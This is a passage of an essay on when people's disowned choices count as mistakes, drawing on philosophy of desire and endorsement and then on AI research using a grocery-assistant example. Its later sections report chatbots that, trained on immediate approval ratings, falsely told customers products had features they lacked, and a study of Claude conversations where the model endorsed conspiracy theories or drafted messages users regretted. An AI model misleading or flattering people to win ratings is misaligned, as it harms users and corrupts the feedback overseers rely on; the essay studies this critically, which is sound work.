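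The students' revised choices matched across the two sessions 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for their initial choices. The increase is small, but it suggests that the students were moving towards settled preferences and not just making their answers consistent with one another. Whether settled preferences should carry more authority than passing ones is a philosophical question.

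### When economists discount a choice

Economists who evaluate a tax or a ban can rarely ask everyone affected to revise their choices. Following work by Bernheim and Rangel in the 2000s, many treat people's choices as a guide to their welfare but exclude those that show signs of error. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) lists the main reasons for excluding a choice. Each reason could apply to grocery choices and could mislead an assistant.

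| Reason to discount a choice | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person misunderstood the options | She thinks the crisps are low in salt | She might have bought them anyway |
| Something impaired her understanding | She orders while half asleep | She may know her usual snacks well enough |
| Her choices contradict each other | She prefers nuts to crisps on Monday and crisps to nuts on Tuesday | She may like both equally |
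| Another option was better in every way | She buys two small packets when one large packet costs less | Small packets may help her eat less |
| Experts or most people find the choice unreasonable | She spends a tenth of her budget on crisps | She may simply love crisps |

Bernheim and colleagues call such choices "improvable" rather than mistaken. A choice is improvable if a helper who had the same information, knew the person's aims and could work out the best option perfectly would choose differently. When the shopper reorders last week's crispbread without comparing forty brands, she isn't making a mistake, because it is sensible to save the time. Her choice may still be improvable, because an assistant can compare all forty in a moment and could suggest a better brand without treating the old order as an error.

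Researchers tested three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In a typical problem, participants chose between $14 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $30. A matching problem offered $14 or "0.5 × $30" with no risk, so one answer was clearly right. Before choosing, some participants filled in a table of the possible payments and their chances, which showed whether they had understood the problem.

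Participants got 11 per cent of the tables for the risky problems wrong. In the problems with a guaranteed payment, they took it 75 per cent of the time when their tables were right and 67 per cent when they were wrong. People who maximised their average winnings would have taken it half the time, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the caution. But in the problems without risk, participants often answered wrongly even when their tables were correct, so understanding the options doesn't guarantee that someone will choose well.

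When asked how confident they were, many people reported low confidence because they didn't know whether they would be lucky, or because the two options seemed about equally good, so low confidence wasn't a reliable sign of a mistake. The third method looks for the same habit in problems where it is plainly an error. By this method, people's caution about small risks looked like something they could improve, whereas by the confidence method their lack of caution did. Some participants had also mistaken the matching problems for gambles, and among those who hadn't, most of the resemblance between their answers to these problems and their choices about gambles disappeared. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither method can yet reliably find the errors that the tables miss.

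They consider it worse to discard a sound choice than to keep a poor one, because an analyst can always add another test for poor choices and because overruling people requires strong evidence. An assistant could have such evidence if the shopper had misread a label. It is much harder to prove that someone who knows all the facts cares about the wrong things. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of sugary drinks. A researcher can show that people don't know the health risks, but if they know them and still think the drinks are worth it, no further fact will prove them wrong. Similarly, if the shopper knows exactly how much salt is in her crisps, the assistant can't establish from the facts alone that she gives salt too little weight, and only she can say that she does.

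## Whether a disowned choice is a mistake: second-order desires and endorsement

Suppose the shopper does say that she gives salt too little weight, but still buys crisps most evenings. She is siding with one of her desires against another, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make buying the crisps a mistake.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) started much of the modern debate by distinguishing two levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat crisps. A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have or to act on. Wanting to have a desire doesn't always mean wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order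 volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt argues that siding with that desire makes it more truly the addict's own, and lets the addict meaningfully say that the craving is an outside force. The willing addict is delighted with the craving. The wanton addict may also feel torn between taking the drug and abstaining, but doesn't care which desire they act on.

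All three addicts take the drug, so a record of their drug use wouldn't tell them apart, but other behaviour might. The unwilling addict tries every cure, while the willing addict would try to revive the craving if it faded. The shopper's evening orders are similarly ambiguous, and what she does when she has no craving may reveal more.

Frankfurt's account of free will and responsibility suggests testing for a mistake by asking whether the person acted on a desire they didn't want to act on, though Frankfurt does not say that the unwilling addict makes a mistake. Under this test, a lack of self-control is not enough to make a choice a mistake. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the willing and the unwilling addict both lack control over what they do and differ only in whether it expresses who they are. Similarly, if the shopper says "I can't help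 buying crisps", she may still be happy to buy them.

Even by this test, she could sincerely disown the crisps and be wrong. Frankfurt accepts that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as easily as about their first-order ones. Second-order desires can also conflict. If she wants to be strict about food but also wants to be relaxed about it, and hasn't settled which, she may have no second-order volition that eating the crisps could violate. Frankfurt also places no restriction on how people form these volitions, so if she turned against crisps on a whim, her volition would count as much as one she had considered for a month.

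### Desires and values

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a second-order desire should have more authority than any other desire. If the shopper wants her aim of eating less salt to win, Watson would say she has only added another desire to the conflict. She might not care whether this new desire prevails, just as the wanton addict doesn't care about the craving, and a third-order desire supporting it would raise the same problem. Frankfurt had answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. Watson considers this arbitrary. If the commitment has authority, that authority must come from something other than its being a higher-order desire.

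*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) raises the related objection that if wanting to have a desire makes it one's own, then wanting to have a belief should presumably do the same, which the paper finds implausible. A gambler may want to believe that tomorrow will be lucky, but that doesn't make the belief any more the gambler's own than the suspicion that it won't be.

Watson instead distinguishes what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into the opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the aims and principles they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Watson thinks people usually use their values to judge actions rather than their own desires. The shopper asks herself what to eat and judges that less salt would be better.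 She wants her aim to prevail because of that judgement, so her second-order desire comes from her values and does not give them their authority.

This gives a clearer test of whether the crisps were a mistake, but her remarks may not reveal her values. Watson notes that a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgement. At eight in the evening she may say that crisps are well worth having, though she would deny it before and after. Upbringing can mislead her in the other direction. Watson describes people who feel guilty about divorce and would call it wicked, but see no good reason to stay married. Similarly, if she grew up in a home where snacks were shameful, she might call the crisps a mistake even though they conflict with nothing she values.

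A craving also doesn't show that eating the crisps conflicts with her values. Watson points out that eating is worth enjoying largely because people get hungry, and that people who lived on tasteless nutrition capsules would lose something of value. She may value a salty snack after a long day in much the same way.

An obvious reply is that values need authority too. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that unless Watson can show why someone's values are rational, the regress has only moved from desires to values. Watson's 1987 essay *Free Action and Free Will* concedes another weakness, which is that people sometimes fully embrace an action they don't judge to be best. The shopper could think a salty birthday dinner is a bad idea by her own standards, yet eat it with complete enthusiasm and without regret.

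### Where endorsement stops

In later work Frankfurt tried to explain what ends the regress. *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) compares committing to a desire to checking a sum. Someone could check the answer forever, but can reasonably stop once they are confident that further checks would agree. Similarly, a person can commit to a desire once they expect more reflection to reveal no conflict. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt added that a wholehearted person is satisfied with their desires, meaning they have no inclination to change them. Satisfaction doesn't need further endorsement because it is the absence of restlessness rather than another attitude.

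Critics doubt that this works. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, questions whether any of these additions stops the regress. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the account fails because it still depends on people's attitudes towards their own desires. Rostbøll, in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, interprets the later Frankfurt as equating freedom with being satisfied with one's desires as a whole. But people can become satisfied by giving up. If the shopper tries for ten years to eat less salt and then stops minding, she may have learned that salt never mattered to her, or she may just be worn out, and she would be equally satisfied either way.

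Michael Bratman, in essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), traces authority to plans. A self-governing policy is a general intention about how much weight to give a desire when deciding what to do. The shopper might adopt a policy of giving her evening craving no weight when she orders food. In Bratman's view, such a policy represents her standpoint because it connects what she does today with what she did last month and plans to do next year, and that continuity is part of what makes her one person over time. She must also be satisfied with the policy, which means she has no other policy that undermines it.

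Policies can settle questions that values leave open. The shopper may think that a cautious diet and a relaxed one are both good ways to live, and adopt the cautious one. Crisps then conflict with her policy, even though her values didn't rule them out. But a single complaint on Sunday is weak evidence of a policy. She might be announcing a new policy starting with next week's orders, or she might only be in a bad mood. Policies can also be foolish, so breaking one isn't always a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives the philosopher Richard Holton's example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. It would be far worse to keep this resolution at any cost than to give in and drink.

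### Huckleberry Finn

Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman all use some form of reflection to determine which motives are a person's own. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) denies that reflection should have this role, using an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. He believes, like everyone around him, that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to do it, which he thinks is right. But when the chance comes, he can't go through with it. He decides that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy.

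Philosophers use "akrasia" for acting against one's own best judgement. Arpaly calls Huck's case inverse akrasia, because the action he condemns is right. On the reading she favours, Huck has been noticing for weeks that Jim thinks, talks and worries much as he does. He surprises himself by apologising to Jim. Huck never concludes from these observations that Jim is his equal, but they are why he can't betray Jim. He therefore acts for a good reason without knowing that it is one. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had argued in *Praise, Blame, and the Whole Self* (1999) that Huck deserves praise and that his official opinions are a poor guide to who he is.

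Huck's self-diagnosis is wrong in almost every way. He thinks that he should have turned Jim in (the verdict), that he failed out of cowardice (the cause), and that property law is what counts (the standard). An assistant that accepted this diagnosis would help him return Jim to slavery.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, by contrast, thinks Huck acts from mere sympathy, as a boy too soft-hearted to see a man in chains. Arpaly accepts that Huck would deserve no praise if sympathy were his only motive. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its last part, doesn't support either philosopher's lesson. That challenges their readings of Twain, but their argument only requires that people like Arpaly's Huck be possible. Arpaly also gives the more familiar example of a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches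 selfishness, but loses sleep helping classmates.

The story shows that a sincere person can be wrong about what is right. It shows less clearly that Huck is wrong about what he cares about. Readers side with his actions partly because they know slavery is evil, but that is not evidence of what he cares about. He may care about both Jim and respectability, and overestimate how much respectability matters to him.

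To settle this, we need an account of caring that doesn't rely on what people say. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes one by Sripada. Someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, tries to keep that motivation alive if it fades, tends to judge the thing favourably, and feels good or bad as it does well or badly. A person can have this pattern without endorsing it, or believe they have it when they don't. Sripada's example is a man with a puritanical upbringing who thinks he cares about sexual propriety but shows none of these signs.

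Rudy-Hiller mentions a case with less moral weight, in which someone who has kept a kosher diet since childhood suddenly realises that its rules mean nothing to her. The day before, she would probably have sincerely called a non-kosher meal a mistake. Rudy-Hiller distinguishes accepting a norm, which serves something the person cares about, from being in its grip through habit or social pressure. This case is better evidence than Huck's that people can sincerely judge a choice by a standard they don't care about, because we don't have to decide whether the diet is right.

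If the shopper cares about salt, she should take some interest in the salt in bread and soup, feel pleased after a low-salt week, and renew her resolve when it weakens. If crisps are the only salty food that bothers her, and only after someone comments on them, she is probably in the grip of a norm.

Rudy-Hiller also considers a version of the example in which Huck overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over. Huck would be acting against his deepest concerns, but most people would still blame him. Rudy-Hiller concludes that people can be responsible for acting on a judgement that doesn't reflect what they care about. A test of what the shopper is responsible for could therefore give the wrong answer about what she wants.

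### Acting wisely against one's own judgement

Arpaly argued in a 2000 article that people can be more rational when they act against their best judgement than when they follow it. Her example is Emily, who believes she should finish her chemistry doctorate. She grows restless and sad, but ignores these feelings whenever she reconsiders. One day she quits on an impulse and thinks she is being irrational, though chemistry doesn't in fact suit her talents. In the version told in *Acting rationally* (2019), Emily can explain years later why she was so unhappy, and sees that she left for good reasons.

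If someone had asked Emily on the day she quit, she might well have called quitting a mistake, and she would later have taken that back. Arpaly argues that a person's best judgement is "just another belief", and that Emily's leaving fits far more of what she believes and wants than staying would. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage from Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* which says that acting against one's judgement in such cases is only trivially irrational, while following it would be significantly irrational.

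Arpaly argues that people constantly act for reasons they aren't aware of, in reply to the objection that nobody can. A tennis player returns a serve brilliantly without time to deliberate. A conclusion can "dawn" on someone after long exposure to evidence they never consciously weighed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional reply, that Emily's thinking is still defective because she ignored her own conclusion about what to do. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, tries to do justice to both sides by distinguishing two versions of the rule she broke:

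Narrow: if you judge that you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it.

Wide: rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

The narrow version requires Emily to stay in chemistry. The wide version forbids only judging that she should stay while not intending to, so she can end the conflict by staying or by giving up the judgement. Hinchman argues that giving up the judgement counts as reasoning if her reluctance has given her good grounds to mistrust it, but not if she has merely forgotten it or is rebelling against herself.

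The shopper could reason the same way. If she keeps ordering crisps despite her resolution, she might conclude that the resolution was wrong, but she might also be making excuses. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that people who give in to temptation but stay clear about their reasons are usually more rational than those who talk themselves out of their resolutions. So if the shopper orders crisps and says "I know I shouldn't", she may be thinking more clearly than someone who finds an excuse every evening.

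What the inclination responds to helps show whether the person's judgement is mistaken. Emily's unhappiness responded to real features of her work and would presumably have eased in a career that suited her. If the shopper's desire for crisps depends only on how tired she is or where they appear on the screen, it gives her little reason to doubt her judgement. But if she still wants them when she is rested, and really enjoys them, she may have set herself a diet that doesn't suit her.

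*Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (Harman, 2007) draws similar advice from Arpaly's examples. People who feel inclined to act against their considered judgement shouldn't assume the inclination is irrational, since it may rest on reasons they haven't put into words. Instincts can also be wrong, and people should be suspicious of those that suit a motive they know to be bad. But they can misjudge the motive too. Someone who worries about being power-hungry may have too little self-esteem to accept a reasonable ambition.

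### Reporting a desire and making up one's mind

So far the shopper's message has been treated as evidence, which may or may not be accurate. Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), argues that people have another way of knowing their own minds. When someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally look at the sky, not at your past behaviour, and make up your mind about the weather. Your answer has an authority that nobody else's observations of you could have.

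Treating oneself as an object of study can weaken this authority. As O'Brien explains Moran's argument, a person who learns from evidence that they hold a belief may know that they hold it without being committed to its truth. Moran uses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Judging by his record, he will probably gamble tonight. But if he treats his resolution as just one more fact about his psychology, he has already half abandoned it, because its force depends on his standing by it.

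A shopper who says that Thursday's crisps were a mistake may be reporting how the order compared with what she wanted at the time, and she could be wrong about that. She may instead be deciding to take salt into account from now on, which she can do even if her explanation of Thursday's order is pure confabulation. McGeer compares people's authority over their own attitudes to a maker's knowledge of what they make, and argues that we owe people deference about those attitudes as long as we treat them as rational and responsible.

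A decision has limits that a report doesn't. It can't change what the shopper wanted last month, so it doesn't make choosing crisps then a mistake. It may also fail to change what she wants later, because a craving needn't fade when someone decides against it. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* claims only that a judgement about what one wants most sometimes helps to make itself true, as when someone in a record shop wonders whether they want a CD. Watson adds that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence they didn't hold it. If the shopper renounces crisps every Sunday for a year and never hesitates over them on a Thursday, her announcements become less credible as decisions too.

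### Asking a better-informed self

The shopper also has to decide which version of herself should judge the crisps. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) describes someone who ranks career above family at work and family above career at home. Each "self" has its own best judgement, and one may reflect more of what the person cares about. The shopper may have a Saturday self who plans meals and an evening self who knows what the day was like, and each could disown the other's choices.

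Some philosophers appeal instead to an idealised version of the person. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A version of him with full and vivid knowledge of his condition, and no errors of reasoning, would want him to want clear liquids. Railton identifies a person's good with what their idealised version would want them to want.

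The idealised self's role is to advise the actual person, who may need to act differently from it. Michael Smith shows why in *Internal Reasons* (1995), using Watson's example of a defeated squash player. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. The actual player would hit the winner with the racquet if he got that close, so a wise adviser would tell him to leave the court. Likewise, an ideally calm shopper could keep crisps in the cupboard and eat only three. If the real shopper can't stop at three, the advice might be not to buy them.

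David Lewis's version, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), returns to second-order desires. He says that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would value it when we imagined it as fully and vividly as possible. Some people who disown a choice don't meet this condition, and the shopper doesn't meet it on either day. On Sunday she is rested but may barely remember how good crisps taste after a long shift, and on Thursday she knows exactly how they taste but can't vividly imagine a stroke at seventy.

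A fully informed adviser may be impossible. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that such an adviser would need first-hand experience of every life the person might lead, and that some of those lives can't be combined. For example, part of living in an Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are available, and an adviser who had tried the others could never experience that. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but would then have to remember and compare them all at the end. Sobel also worries that such an adviser might see an ordinary life as most of us would see our own after severe brain damage, and prefer that we were dead.

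Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that the adviser would still be the same person in the relevant sense. To appreciate every possible life, someone would need different abilities and feelings, and perhaps a different character. The shopper could reasonably ask why this other person's tastes should decide what she eats for dinner.

These objections don't rule out a weaker use of idealisation. If the shopper would withdraw her complaint on learning one specific fact, such as that her packet contains hardly any salt, she doesn't need a perfect adviser to tell her that the complaint was mistaken. More information helps with errors like this even if the idea of full information makes no sense.

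### Later selves and changed values

Some experiences change what people want as well as what they know. L. A. Paul calls these transformative in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known real example is having a first child, and her fictional one is becoming a vampire. The vampires all recommend it, but only a vampire can know what it is like, and becoming one changes what a person cares about. The vampires' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a human who cares about human things should become one.

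The same problem affects people who look back and disown a choice. Suppose a woman puts off having children, has one at forty, and then says that waiting was a mistake. She may be judging her thirties by values she acquired at forty. If she had stayed childless, she might have been just as sincerely glad of it. Her later view has some value because she has learned what being a parent is like, but that knowledge is hard to separate from how she has changed. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice might ask whether they want to find out who they would become, since they can't compare how the two lives would feel.

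Most grocery purchases aren't transformative, but the same question applies on a smaller scale to the crisps the shopper bought before she cared about salt.

### Endorsing one's own deprivation

Circumstances can also produce the standard by which people judge themselves. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes adaptive preference formation, in which people unknowingly come to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. This differs from deliberately learning to live within one's means, and from discovering by experience that one dislikes something. One way to detect it is to ask whether the preference would reverse if the missing option became available. A shopper who can't afford fresh fish may say she never liked it and call the one fillet she bought a mistake. If she would happily buy fish every week on a higher income,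 her complaint reflects her budget more than her tastes.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), considers more serious cases, such as women who eat less than they need because they believe men should eat first. One of these women might take a full portion, feel guilty, and sincerely call it a mistake. She might be wholehearted, have a settled policy of eating less, and calmly describe it as part of her idea of a good life, so Frankfurt, Bratman and Watson would all struggle to explain what is wrong with her verdict.

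In Khader's account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with basic flourishing, developed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. This test doesn't depend on finding a flaw in the woman's endorsement. It does require a view of what people need, and Khader wants that view to come from discussion across cultures. She also warns against assuming that deprived people can't think for themselves. A woman who eats little may be protecting her place in a household she can't afford to leave. She may want more food and still be making the best of bad options, in which case the remedy is to change the options.

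### What each position says about a disowned choice

The table compares the positions on a single case, in which the shopper sincerely says that her evening crisps were a mistake. Several of these philosophers were writing about freedom, praise or well-being, so the table applies their views to a question they didn't address.

| Position | The crisps were a mistake if | Her sincere verdict could be wrong because |
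|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, early and later | She acted on a desire that she wholeheartedly didn't want to act on | She deceives herself or is still divided |
| Watson | They went against what she values in a cool moment | She is voicing guilt from her upbringing |
| Bratman | They broke a policy she was committed to when she ordered | She has no such policy, or adopted it later |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | They served her deeper concerns worse than abstaining would have | Her conscious opinions don't reflect those concerns |
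| Moran | They conflicted with what she had made up her mind to do | She is deciding about future orders, not describing past ones |
| Railton, Lewis and Smith | A better-informed version of her would have advised against them | She lacks information or can't imagine the alternatives vividly |
| Paul | Her values at the time, and not only her present ones, count against them | Her standard has changed since |
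| Elster and Khader | Her objection would survive better conditions | The objection is itself a product of deprivation |

None of these positions treats her sincerity as enough to make her verdict correct. Frankfurt and Bratman hold that taking a side is part of what makes a standard hers, so if she really has taken one, conflict with her other feelings doesn't refute her. Arpaly and Schroeder instead treat her considered opinion as one attitude among many, which her enjoyment, habits and unspoken reasons can outweigh.

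Theories of when a disowned choice is a mistake would often agree in practice. If a shopper who complains about her evening crisps also checks the salt on soup labels, asks the assistant to hide the crisps, and repeats her complaint on a relaxed evening with nobody listening, nearly every theory would count the crisps as mistakes. The case is harder if she firmly wants to care about salt but shows no other sign of caring. Frankfurt can say that the crisps go against her will, while Arpaly and Schroeder can say that she has misjudged herself. An assistant can stop suggesting crisps at her request without deciding who is right, but it needs to decide before it uses her old orders to infer what else she wants.

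## When the AI has influenced the person's verdict

The assistant may have given the shopper the idea that her crisps were a mistake. Suppose on Saturday it shows her how often she orders crisps in the evening and adds that tired people often buy snacks they later regret. On Sunday she writes that the crisps were a mistake and that she bought them because she was tired. She may only be repeating the assistant's guess, even though her message seems to confirm it.

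An assistant can also talk her out of a complaint. If it assures her that the crisps are a sensible choice, she may give it a good rating and never call the order a mistake. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training a system on people's approval strengthens whatever answers earn approval, whether they help someone choose well or make a poor choice look good.

### Rating advice before the outcome is known

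Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare two ways of valuing what a person gets from an AI's advice:

foresight value = how well the person expects things to go, given what they believe after the conversation

hindsight value = how well things should go according to a model of the world that the conversation can't influence

Suppose low-salt crisps are worth 1 to the shopper and salty ones −1. A new brand's label doesn't mention salt, and only 30 per cent of such brands are low in salt. If the assistant admits it doesn't know, and she thinks the chances are even, the foresight value of buying a packet is 0. If it tells her the crisps are low in salt and she becomes 90 per cent sure, the foresight value rises to 0.8. The hindsight value is −0.4 in both cases. A rating given straight after the conversation therefore rewards the false assurance, which also makes her more likely to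 buy the packet.

Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation as a remedy. After the conversation, a model predicts what the person will do and what will follow, and the rater sees this prediction before giving a rating. The prediction may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it more favorable by exaggerating, because the prediction doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims about a product.

They also prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by looking only N days ahead:

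value missed ≤ (highest daily reward − lowest daily reward) × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

γ is how much a day's reward counts compared with the day before. Suppose daily rewards run from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, all future days are worth at most 10 in total, and a rater who has seen the first 30 days misses at most 0.38. With γ = 0.999, the future is worth up to 1,000, and the rater can miss as much as 969. A simulated month would therefore be enough to judge the crisps for someone who cares mostly about the coming week, but not for someone who cares about her health over the next few years.

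### The marketplace experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. Each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask a chatbot which of three products had it. A language model simulated the customers, predicted the outcomes and gave the ratings.

A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 0.77. This score, the "true utility", measured success without relying on anyone's opinion.

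Training on immediate ratings made one small chatbot very popular with its customers but very harmful to them. Its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, so at least 71 per cent of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way recommended the cheapest television as having 8K resolution, although it had no information about that set's resolution. Training on ratings given after simulated outcomes lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised average utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

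The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

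| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. Their immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on such ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done (p = 0.47). A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

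The chatbots had learned from simulated customers, and the human participants only tested them. Liang and colleagues checked the simulation against people in ten scenarios. The language model preferred the same shop as the majority of people in all ten, and its purchases matched theirs 95 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the check was small and the task was unusually clear because everyone had been told what to want.

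### What simulated outcomes cannot supply

The shopper's difficulty with crisps is different, because she knows what they are like but is unsure how much she should care about salt. A simulation could show her a likely blood-pressure reading in five years, but not whether that reading matters more to her than the pleasure of the crisps. The equations of Liang and colleagues keep the person's preferences fixed, so the method doesn't address advice that changes what people want. If an assistant persuades the shopper to love salty food, a simulated future in which she is delighted with her crisps may only reflect the persuasion.

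People may also be satisfied because they can't see what they missed. Liang and colleagues describe a simulated customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 one did too. The customer bought the $950 model, and its racks did adjust. The customer had no reason to complain, because the simulation gave no information about the products they had turned down. Showing raters every option would expose this error, and the researchers tested a version that did so with simulated customers. Outside a simulation, though, people rarely find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

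Simulated outcomes can also be inaccurate. Removing the chatbot's incentive to exaggerate doesn't correct a mistaken prediction. If the model underestimates the effects of salt, raters will approve of bad advice about it. Raters who see an outcome are also prone to outcome bias, so they may mark down sound advice that happened to end badly in the simulation.

### Regret in real conversations

Liang's participants learned of their errors within minutes because the researchers told them. Users of a real chatbot often have nobody to tell them. In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They describe a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their values (lasting principles, not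 passing preferences), or their actions conflict with those values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could have these effects. Suppose a user with common symptoms fears a rare disease. The potential for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude says that many conditions cause such symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it simply confirms the user's diagnosis.

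One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test with only four levels. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases of each type occurred in roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

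The researchers also examined about 560,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Overall, 79.8 per cent received a thumbs up, and the rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Users never saw a more careful answer, so the ratings can't show whether they would have preferred one.

A small number of conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. Some users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and appeared to act on them by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most of this second group still expressed belief in the theories rather than regret.

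The ratings showed the same contrast. Approval was well below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but above average where users had adopted false beliefs. People can regret an error only if they notice it, and a false belief can keep them from noticing. Someone who sends a message usually gets a response and can compare the wording with how they would normally write, but someone who believes that colleagues are spying on them may see every denial as further proof.

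Part of the contrast arises because the researchers could recognise a distorted action mainly when the user expressed regret, and users who regret a conversation tend to rate it poorly. They would probably have missed a user who sent an equally uncharacteristic message but was happy with the reply. The low ratings therefore don't show that people usually recognise when an AI has led them to act against their values. The findings about false beliefs are more worrying, because those users approved of conversations that had apparently misled them.

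The regretful users may also have been wrong to regret some of their messages. Many had just been rejected or blocked, so outcome bias could have made a reasonable message look foolish. A user who said "You made me do stupid things" may also have been wrong to blame the chatbot, since they might have sent something similar without its help.

Each transcript also covers only one conversation. A user may regret a message a week later and not return to say so, or may sound convinced and then change their mind after talking to a friend. The researchers therefore think their rates of actual harm, about 1 in 2,100 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions, are probably too low. The figures come from a single chatbot, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

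Similarly, if the grocery assistant has wrongly told the shopper that her crisps are low in salt, she can't report the resulting orders as mistakes until she learns otherwise. Her hit rate for those mistakes will be close to zero, however honest and thoughtful she is.

### Engagement and stated preferences

Social media platforms influence people by choosing what they see, and then learn from their reactions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well those reactions match what people say they want. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

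Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 lower. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger, and the political ones left users feeling worse about people on the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the most recent tweets, so a platform that judged its algorithm by time spent would have missed these problems.

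Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by users' stated preferences, the result was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Agan and colleagues found less favouritism in what Facebook users said they wanted than in what the feed showed them, but they studied favouritism by race and religion. People may be more willing to defend a preference for their own political side when they think about it. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per user to reorder, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so a larger selection might have given a different result.

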